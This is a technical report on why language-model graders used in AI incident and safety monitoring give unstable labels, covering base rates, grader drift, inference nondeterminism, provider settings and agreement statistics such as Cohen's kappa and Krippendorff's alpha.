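# How Unstable AI Graders Distort Trends in Safety Monitoring and Incident Counts

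## What can make an AI incident count rise?

AI incident monitoring means collecting reports of harm or misbehaviour by AI systems and counting them over time to see whether the problem is getting worse. The sources may be news stories, users' posts or a chatbot's own logs. There is usually too much material for people to read, so many monitoring projects now use a language model to decide whether each item is a case of the harm in question. A model that labels or scores a transcript, post or report is called a grader, or a "judge" in many papers. The monthly incident count depends on both events in the world and the grader, and either can change without the other.

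### From raw reports to a monthly number

Most monitoring series go through the same steps, though operators may combine or reorder them.

1. The operator collects items, for example every news story that mentions AI, or a sample of conversations.
2. A cheap filter, such as a keyword search or a small model, discards items that have nothing to do with the subject.
3. The grader reads each remaining item against a rubric, a written statement of what counts as a case, and returns a label or a score.
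4. Where the grader returns a score, the operator sets a threshold, and items above it count as cases.
5. Software or a person merges items that describe the same event.
6. The operator assigns each case to a month, by the date of the event or the date of the report, and adds up.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a news-based monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor keeps only 10 to 30 of the roughly 1,000 AI-related events it analyses each day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

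Late steps in counting can matter as much as early ones. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the same monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. They then removed duplicates and "composite" stories, which describe how chatbots tend to behave rather than one event. One individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show a trend in either direction.

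### What a grader gets right and wrong

Graders come in two main kinds. A prompted grader is a general-purpose language model that receives its rubric in a prompt. A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained specifically for one labelling task. The same few quantities describe the errors of both. To see how these quantities are related, using invented figures, suppose a grader reads 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are actually harmful.

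| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The true rate is the share of items that have the property, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. The flagged rate is the share the grader flags, here 1.89 percent. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the grader flags (90 of 100, or 90 percent), and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases it flags (99 of 9,900, or 1 percent). Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

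This grader is wrong about only 109 conversations in 10,000, yet more than half of its flags are false. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces as many flags as a high success rate on the harmful ones. Real safety problems are often rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 15 conversations in 10,000 were true cases, the grader in the table would flag 13 or 14 of them, along with about 100 others. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It adds that small differences in how it measures such rare events can significantly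 affect the numbers it reports.

### Four sources of an apparent rise

An AI incident count can rise because AI systems do more harm per use, because people use them more, because people notice and report a larger share of the harm, or because the grader has changed. Only the first cause means that each use has become more dangerous, although more use can also harm more people.

Total harm can rise while harm per use falls, as estimates for self-harm conversations suggest. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60 percent to a third. When the researchers added rough margins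 of error, their model gave a 59 percent probability to growing use with falling harm per use, 10 percent to a rise in both, and 32 percent to no reliable classification.

The absolute figures are less reliable than the direction of the change. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so the true number of harmful conversations could be far below 4 million.

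Epidemiologists have long had to separate real increases from apparent ones. *Lesson 5*, a chapter on disease surveillance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists "artifactual" causes of a rise. Some concern reporting, such as publicity that sends more people to the doctor, or a health department that holds back a batch of reports and files them all at once. Others concern how cases are labelled, such as a new definition, a new laboratory test or a laboratory error. A new AI grader is most like a new laboratory test. The CDC also notes that health officials usually treat an apparent increase as real until someone proves otherwise, because their first duty is to protect the public. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the increase happened.

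The United States expanded its surveillance definition of AIDS on January 1, 1993 to include people with HIV who had severe immune suppression or any of three further illnesses. Health departments reported 103,500 cases among people aged 13 and over that year, up 111 percent from 49,016 in 1992, according to the CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. Cases that met the old definition fell by 2 percent. First-quarter reports were 178 percent higher than a year earlier, but the increase shrank to 67 percent by the fourth quarter as departments worked through patients diagnosed in earlier years.

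The CDC could separate the two effects because each report showed which condition had qualified the patient, so it could still count the new year's cases under the old rule. But it warned against reading the 2 percent fall as precise, because some patients counted under the new criteria may also have had one of the old qualifying illnesses that nobody then reported. A monitoring project that replaces its grader and keeps no labels from the old one cannot make even this imperfect comparison.

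### Correcting for use and reporting

Public health also has methods for removing the effects of use and reporting from a count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies several of them to the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from the press that held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The paper studies self-driving cars and deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people.

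An incident from May may not reach the database until September, so counts for the latest months are too low at first. To correct for this, researchers estimate from past records how long reports take to arrive, then scale up recent months by the share they expect to be missing. Epidemiologists call this technique nowcasting. The mean delay was 170 days for self-driving cars. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and about 98 percent of incidents arrived within four months. Even so, the correction can multiply the most recent month's deepfake count by as much as five, so the end of the curve depends heavily on the delay model.

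An incident count can also rise with exposure, the amount of use that gives harm an opportunity to occur. Exposure is unusually well measured for autonomous vehicles, because companies that test them in California must report their mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database gained 39 incidents while the cars drove 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The raw monthly count was essentially flat and the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, but neither trend was statistically significant (for the rate, p = 0.274, meaning that chance alone would often produce a slope this steep). Abraham and colleagues take the contrast to suggest that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, drives the count. The data are compatible with that but do not establish it, particularly since the mileage covers only California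 while the incidents also come from elsewhere.

Nobody records how often people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues use a proxy: the number of "stars", a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake tools have on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months. The most recent data show the weakness of this proxy. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the data, yet the adjusted risk, which is incidents relative to the star index, was close to its long-run average because the index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk had really returned to normal or the star index had just grown faster than the incident count.

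The regression model of the monthly counts also includes Google searches for the word "deepfake" as a measure of media attention. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, although this estimate was also uncertain (p = 0.121). When the model includes both exposure and attention, the lasting shift in deepfake risk falls in March 2022, whereas raw counts surged only in 2023.

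The car data also allow a direct check on reporting, since California requires companies to report collisions whether or not the press covers them. The monthly database counts and the official collision counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). In October 2023, the operator Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database count rose slightly over the same months because press coverage of the incident had spiked.

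None of the corrections accounts for labelling errors. A tool built on a language model assigned every incident in the database to a category, and the procedure selects incidents by category, so a wrong label adds or removes an incident before any correction begins. Abraham and colleagues list media hype, thin coverage of the early years, equal weight for trivial and grave incidents, and late reports as limitations of the deepfake series, but they do not list mislabelling. The tool could also change while the series is running, since Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes it as sending each incident to "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", a model that Anthropic periodically replaces. If a new version put more borderline stories in the deepfake category, the corrections based on GitHub stars and search volumes would not account for the extra incidents, and the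 adjusted curve would show them as added risk.

### Noise and drift

Two kinds of grader instability affect a trend differently. Run noise is the variation in labels when the same grader labels the same input again with the same prompt. It scatters the labels around a stable average. Grader drift is a sudden or gradual change over time in how a grader labels the same material, which moves the average.

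In a second invented example, 200 of 10,000 conversations are borderline, and on any run the grader flags each of them with probability one half, independently of the rest. These conversations contribute 100 flags on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A second run would usually give a somewhat different total, but rarely one more than 20 away from the first. If the project grades a hundred times as many conversations, the average contribution is 10,000 flags and the standard deviation is about 71, or less than 1 percent of that average. Grading more conversations thus makes the variation between runs smaller relative to the count, provided the errors are independent.

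If a change in the grader raises the probability of a flag from 0.5 to 0.6, the contribution rises from 100 to 120 in the small sample and from 10,000 to 12,000 in the large one, a 20 percent increase in both. Collecting more data makes this increase look more certain, because the usual margin of error shrinks while the increase stays at 20 percent. A change in the false-positive rate can distort the count even more. If the grader in the table began flagging 2 percent of harmless conversations instead of 1 percent, its total would rise from 189 to 288, an increase of 52 percent, with no change in the conversations.

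Drift often begins when one grading model replaces another. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring live AI systems, notes that a new version or a silent update to a prompt or policy can change a grader's scoring without notice. An alarm might then mean that the monitored system has got worse or that the grader has changed. A grader that stays the same can also lose accuracy if the material moves away from what its designers tested. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a non-safety task, in which a team grades short texts that explain why a service recommends an item. The team has people label about 300 of these texts each week and chooses more of them from the newest part of the catalogue, where it expects trouble first. Grading old texts again would miss this kind of problem, since the grader would label them just as before.

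A constant bias distorts a trend less than a changing one. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable errors cancel when two periods are compared, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol". They cannot control whether the protocol stays fixed for their own self-harm estimates, because these depend on figures from OpenAI, which says that its tools evolve and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

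Mileage, user numbers and independent records of harm help show how much of a published rise could come from changes in use and reporting. Estimating the grader's share requires repeated runs on the same items to measure run noise, and labels from both the old and new graders on the same items (dual grading) to measure the effect of switching graders.

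## Why does the same grader label the same transcript differently?

A grader can label a transcript "harmful" in one run and "harmless" in the next, even when the model and the prompt are the same. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and the computers that run them round numbers differently depending on how many requests they are handling. Some operators can switch off the random choice, but the rounding differences usually remain. These tiny differences can change the label when two labels are almost equally likely.

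### Drawing a label at random

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the probabilities favor the highest-scoring tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

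Suppose a grader must answer "harmful" or "harmless", and at temperature 1 "harmful" has a probability of 0.7 for some transcript. On average, three runs in ten will return "harmless", and two runs will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "harmful" to about 0.84, and at 0.1 it exceeds 0.999. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score, so the label no longer shows that the transcript is still ambiguous.

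Temperature can also change the average number of flags. In an invented example, a grader at temperature 1 has a 0.2 probability of flagging each of 300 transcripts and a 0.8 probability of flagging each of another 100. On average it flags 60 from the first group and 80 from the second, for a total of 140. At temperature 0 it flags only the 100 in the second group. When the harm is rare, more transcripts probably fall just below the threshold for a flag than just above it, so turning sampling on would tend to raise the count.

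Many graders write out their reasoning before they give a label. Each token of that reasoning is a random draw that affects every later token. When grading a dark joke about self-harm, for example, one run may start by considering the joking tone and another by considering the method the joke mentions. This reasoning may almost determine the label, so the first run could give "harmless" a probability of 0.99 while the second gives "harmful" 0.99. The probability of the final label is therefore a poor measure of how much the labels vary between runs. Reasoning can also make labels steadier if it leads most runs to the same consideration, so its net effect has to be measured for each grader.

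### Rounding on a busy server

A model often gives different text for the same input even at temperature 0, which should make its output identical every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to how servers group the additions in their calculations.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can affect its result. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, adding 1230, 4 and 4 gives two different answers:

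- (1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 both times.
- 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240, because 1238 rounds to 1240.

Running a language model involves sums of thousands of numbers. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can do a request's sums from beginning to end. When the batch is small, there are more cores than requests, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then combine the partial results. The same sum could therefore come to 1230 on a busy server and 1240 on a quiet one.

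A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests share its batch. Standard serving software mostly lacks this property. Someone who sends a transcript to a hosted model cannot see or control the other traffic, so the resulting differences in its output look random to them.

Engineers had often blamed these differences on a race between processor cores, in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines points out that the calculations a language model uses to produce text normally avoid such races. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

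"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, was asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical after the routines that add up long rows of numbers were replaced with batch-invariant versions, whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together.

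The replacement routines keep the order of addition fixed at every batch size. In attention, one part of the model, ordinary software might, for example, cut a row of 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of pieces under another load. The new version always cuts it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Fixing the order rules out some of the shortcuts that keep every core busy. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code.

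The guarantee of identical results holds only on the same hardware and software versions. In a long monitoring series, a grader that is perfectly repeatable in March could therefore label a few borderline items differently after its operator switches to new processors in April.

### Changed text and changed labels

The 80 distinct answers to the Feynman prompt don't give an error rate for labels, because a grader's explanation can vary in wording from run to run and still end in the same label. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City, and a fact-checker would mark them the same way.

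Whether a label changes between runs depends on how close the alternatives are at the tokens that decide it. A grader that returns only a label has even less room to diverge, since it writes just a token or two. But a borderline transcript could produce a near tie at the first token, whereas the opening of a famous physicist's biography is unusually predictable.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this closeness directly by recording token probabilities instead of comparing finished texts. They ran four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, batching each test question with 1 to 15 others and repeating each setup 50 times. They compared the runs only up to the first point where the texts diverged, so the probabilities they compared always followed the same words.

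Across the 50 runs, about 90 percent of the probabilities for the ten most likely tokens at each step varied by less than 0.01 percent, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The pattern was similar for all the models and processors, and for versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger batches produced more variation.

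The pattern arises from softmax, the formula that converts raw scores into probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs the raw scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the same disturbance can change the probability by a larger or smaller amount. With two possible labels, the probability p of "harmful" depends on the gap between their scores, and a small change in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If rounding shifts the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.991.

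At temperature 0, even a shift of this size rarely changes a one-word label. A transcript at 0.70 keeps its label when rounding moves it to 0.68 or 0.72, and only one very close to 0.50 can flip. A grader that reasons first is more likely to change its label, because a near tie between possible next words anywhere in the reasoning can change all the text that follows. Fu and colleagues therefore expect models that give shorter answers to be less affected.

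They also conclude that rounding will affect generated text when the temperature is above zero. That effect should be small for a one-word label. If the probability of "harmful" varies between 0.68 and 0.72 from run to run, the grader still returns "harmful" about 70 percent of the time, and sampling causes nearly all the disagreement.

Borderline items therefore cause most of the run noise under either setting. The invented batch of 10,000 conversations in the previous section had 200 borderline ones, each with a 0.5 probability of a flag. Suppose another 9,700 are plainly harmless, with a probability of 0.001, and 100 are plainly harmful, with a probability of 0.99. A conversation with probability p of a flag adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, so the borderline group adds 50, the harmless group 9.7 and the harmful group 1. The borderline conversations are 2 percent of the batch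 but produce 82 percent of the variance. A rubric that settled more of these cases would reduce run noise, while one that improved only the easy cases would barely change it.

### How often labels flip

*The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as graders on 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, writing, factual knowledge and ethics. For each task, each grader compared the same two answers 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The flip rate is the share of trials in which the verdict differs from the grader's most common verdict on that task.

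| Grader | Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | Median flip rate, temperature 1 | Mean flip rate, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 6.0% | 7.9% |

Setting the temperature to 0 removed 79 percent of the flips for GPT-4o-mini but only 43 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 tasks, and on one of those its verdicts split evenly.

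The noise was uneven across tasks, as the gap between the means and the medians shows. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10, but each had a flip rate above 20 percent on 8 others. Yagubyan divides the tasks into 14 easy ones, with an average flip rate of 2.9 percent, and 15 hard ones, with an average of 23.6 percent. Tasks counted as hard if their flip rate was 10 percent or more, so the contrast is partly a result of the definition. Still, the concentration of flips in certain tasks fits the token-probability results. The unstable tasks were mostly in coding, writing and reasoning, where the better answer is often a matter of opinion.

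Part of the measured instability may come from answer order rather than run noise. Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between trials, so the prompt was not identical each time, and GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 tasks. A grader with a strong preference for one position could flip whenever the order changed, even if its arithmetic and sampling were repeatable. Yagubyan attributes the flips at temperature 0 to rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers, but the design cannot separate those causes from the shuffling. The figures of 2.8 and 7.9 percent therefore probably overstate the effect of rounding alone. Answer order cannot affect a safety grader that reads one transcript at a time.

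The tasks were also unusually hard to judge, because Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good. When the graders scored the answers separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Most conversations in ordinary chatbot traffic are plainly harmless, so a safety grader should flip on a much smaller share of them. The share will be higher among items that an earlier filter has flagged as suspicious. Two of the 29 tasks concerned ethics, the category closest to safety labelling. GPT-4o-mini never flipped on these two, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27 percent. Two tasks are too few to support a general rate, but they show that one grader's stability can be a poor guide to another's.

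The separate scores are closer to how many safety graders work. Across repeated trials at temperature 1, the score for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. If an operator flags every transcript that scores 7 or more, variation of that size would often change the label of a transcript that averages close to 7, but would almost never change the label of one that averages 3.

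Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict removes some of this noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6 percent of the time. Three trials raised the figure to about 90 percent and eleven to 95 percent, but the hard tasks needed 15 trials to reach 90 percent. When a grader is split about evenly between two labels, the majority can change from one set of trials to the next, and more trials only show that the item is borderline.

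### What hosted services promise

Most large providers do not promise identical answers to identical requests. Some let the user set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* offers only a "best effort" at the same response when the seed is fixed. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on Azure, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the system fingerprint, an identifier for the server configuration, both stay the same. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for the company's programming library, says that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. Cohere does tell users that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that model updates may invalidate the seed.

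Several providers have also removed the temperature setting from their newer models. The table combines the rules from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Google's developer guide, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

| Models | Temperature setting | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not supported while reasoning is on | Optional |
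| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored; future models will return an error | Adjustable level |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Users must leave it out | Always available; the model decides when and how much |

According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that earlier model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting on Amazon's cloud. A monitoring project that relies on temperature 0 therefore cannot keep that setting if it moves to any of these Claude or Gemini models. With OpenAI, it can keep the setting only on models that allow reasoning to be turned off.

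A setting that the service ignores is riskier than one it rejects, because an error message alerts the operator to the change. OpenRouter relays requests to many providers' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature it receives. Claude Opus 4.7 already did the same, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. An operator could replace an older grader with one of these models, leave "temperature: 0" in the code and believe that sampling was still off. The labels would become noisier, and the average number of flags could also shift, as in the example of 100 flags becoming 140. These effects would be in addition to any difference between the two models' judgements.

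Labels can still vary between runs under the replacement controls. Google advises users who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing part of the prompt. Clearer rules can move a borderline transcript's probability of receiving a given label towards 0 or 1, but they do not stop the software from sampling. Anthropic offers an effort setting that controls how deeply the model reasons, but the wording and length of that reasoning can still vary between runs.

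OpenAI has also removed access to token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Fu and colleagues had suggested that an operator might estimate the effect of rounding from the token probabilities of a single run, which would take much less computation than grading everything repeatedly. This method is unavailable on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so an operator who uses them as graders has to repeat the runs to measure how much the labels vary.

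An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can set the temperature to 0, use batch-invariant routines like those Thinking Machines published, and keep the hardware and software fixed. Every rerun should then return the same label, even for transcripts where the grader's probabilities are almost evenly split between labels. To find those transcripts, the operator would still need to inspect the token probabilities or rerun the grader with sampling turned on.

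## How should agreement between grading runs be measured?

An operator can check a grader by running it twice on the same transcripts and comparing the labels. The comparison can show how much individual labels vary and whether the monthly count would have changed. Most published agreement statistics measure only label variation, so they can be identical for two pairs of runs even though the count holds steady in one pair and doubles in the other.

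### Counting matches

Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same label in both runs, and it works for any set of categories. With more than two runs, an operator can either average over all pairs of runs or count only the items whose label never changes. The two results can differ widely. If a grader flags a transcript with probability 0.9, two runs agree on it 82 percent of the time, but five runs are unanimous only 59 percent of the time. A figure for unanimous agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

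The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the grader's most common label for an item. It suits categorical labels and needs many runs. If a grader is evenly split between two labels, its flip rate on that item averages 25 percent over three runs and 44 percent over 50, so rates from experiments with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. With three possible labels, the rate can exceed 50 percent. In Yagubyan's experiment, which allowed ties, GPT-4.1-mini reached 56 percent on one reasoning task.

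A flip rate is also lower than the rate at which two runs disagree. Yagubyan subtracts the mean flip rate of 13.6 percent from 100 and compares the resulting 86 percent with the 81 percent agreement between human raters in an earlier study. But the 86 percent measures how often a run matches the grader's own majority verdict, not how often two runs match each other. Leaving ties aside, that mean flip rate implies that two runs disagree between 14 and 24 percent of the time, so the graders may have been no more consistent than the human raters.

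### Allowing for chance

Two graders that each flagged a random 5 percent of transcripts would still agree on 90.5 percent of them, because most transcripts would get no flag from either. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 traces of babies' heartbeats. One labels 6 traces abnormal, and the other labels those 6 and 3 others abnormal. They agree on 17 of 20, or 85 percent. If each had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

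Kappa suits unordered categories and two sets of labels, but its value depends heavily on how common each category is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two tables that both have 85 percent agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where the two categories are about equally common, but 0.32 in the table where one category covers nearly nine items in ten. A monitoring project's kappa could therefore fall because the harm became rarer, with no change in how the grader treats any transcript.

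Kappa and percent agreement can also be based on different items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 graders with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a collection of conversations in which a rater picks the better of two chatbots or declares a tie. Percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 85 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But at that level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to only 67 percent agreement. The rest of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out conversations that people called a tie.

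For ordered scores, such as severity from 1 to 10, ordinary kappa counts a 6 against a 7 as just as bad as a 1 against a 10. Quadratic weighted kappa instead weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the scores. It can be written as

κ(w) = 2 × covariance / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average scores in the two runs and s₁² and s₂² are their variances. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and a new grader gives every transcript exactly one point more than the old one. Weighted kappa is 8 / (4 + 4 + 1), or 0.89. Random differences with no change in the average can produce the same 0.89. Yet if the operator counts every transcript that scores 7 or more, the one-point shift turns every old 6 into a case, while random differences move transcripts across the threshold in both directions.

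Correlation is worse still for this purpose, since it stays at 1 when every score rises by the same amount. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that 12 graders' correlations with human essay scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Krippendorff's alpha handles the widest range of labels. Its formula is

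α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha lets the user choose how to measure the distance between two labels. For unordered categories, any mismatch has a distance of 1. For ranks, the distance grows with the number of ranks between the labels, and for numerical scores it is the squared difference. Alpha accepts any number of runs and works with missing labels, which helps when a hosted grader occasionally times out or refuses to answer. By convention, researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

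| Measure | Labels it suits | Main weakness for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | Close to 100 percent whenever harm is rare |
| Flip rate | Categories, with many runs of one grader | Tends to grow with the number of runs |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, two sets of labels | Changes with how common the harm is |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Ordered scores, two sets of labels | Mixes overall shifts with random differences |
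| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers, any number of runs | Ignores which grader gave which label |

For numerical scores, many papers report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than between runs. It looks poor in Yagubyan's experiment, at 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, because nearly all the answers were good and there was little real variation between them. The same noise of about 0.6 points would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.92 if the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2.

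### "Rating Roulette"

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight graders three times each on the same material, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. None of the tasks concerned safety. The graders compared 761 pairs of conversations on MT-Bench and labelled each news summary in SummaC as consistent or inconsistent with its article. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

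| Grader | MT-Bench | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.563 | 0.788 |

Only Qwen3 on SummaC came close to an alpha of 0.8. If the two SummaC labels were equally common, the alphas would mean that two Llama runs disagreed on about a third of the summaries and two Qwen3 runs on about a tenth.

Qwen3 was the most consistent grader on MT-Bench, yet it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of comparisons. When three runs are not unanimous, at most one of the three pairs agrees. Two runs of Qwen3 therefore agreed, on average, on between 61 and 74 percent of comparisons.

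The graders also scored the 1,700 summaries in a third collection, SummEval, from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency. All three graders had low alphas for fluency, the only quality on which Llama was the steadiest. So an operator who has tested a grader on one question cannot assume that it will be equally steady on another. The low alphas for fluency may be partly due to the statistic itself, because alpha falls when most items deserve the same score.

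On SummaC, Haldar and Hockenmaier added worked examples to the prompt, asked the graders to reason step by step, and tried both together, but alpha changed by less than 0.02 each time. Taking the majority label of the three runs slightly raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), from 79.4 to 80.6 percent for Qwen3 and from 69.8 to 72.3 percent for DeepSeek.

Other experiments have found much steadier graders. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models with three prompts, five times each at temperature 0, and the lowest percent agreement was 95.54. The difference is probably due partly to temperature and partly to MT-Bench, where many comparisons are close. "Rating Roulette" shows how unsteady older open-weight models can be at their recommended settings, but it does not give a typical rate for safety graders.

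### Ten thousand transcripts

Safety labels are usually much more lopsided than verdicts on conversations or summaries. In an invented example, an operator grades 10,000 transcripts twice. In Case A, the same grader does both runs. In Case B, an old grader does the first run and a new grader does the second.

| | Case A: same grader twice | Case B: old grader, then new |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 20 | 20 |
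| Flagged only the first time | 10 | 0 |
| Flagged only the second time | 10 | 20 |
| Never flagged | 9,960 | 9,960 |
| Total count | 30, then 30 | 20, then 40 |
| Percent agreement | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Positive agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The agreement of 99.8 percent is high mainly because nearly all the matches are transcripts that neither run flagged. Random flagging at the same rates would give 99.4 percent. Positive agreement leaves these transcripts out. It is twice the number of transcripts flagged in both runs, divided by the total number of flags in the two runs, which here is 40 / 60 in both cases. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend such category-specific measures when the trait of interest is rare, because agreement on the negatives otherwise dominates the result.

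Positive agreement also shows how little evidence the comparison contains. Only 40 of the 10,000 transcripts received a flag in either run, and the 95 percent confidence interval based on those 40 transcripts is about 0.51 to 0.79. Reporting the 10,000 without the 40 would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

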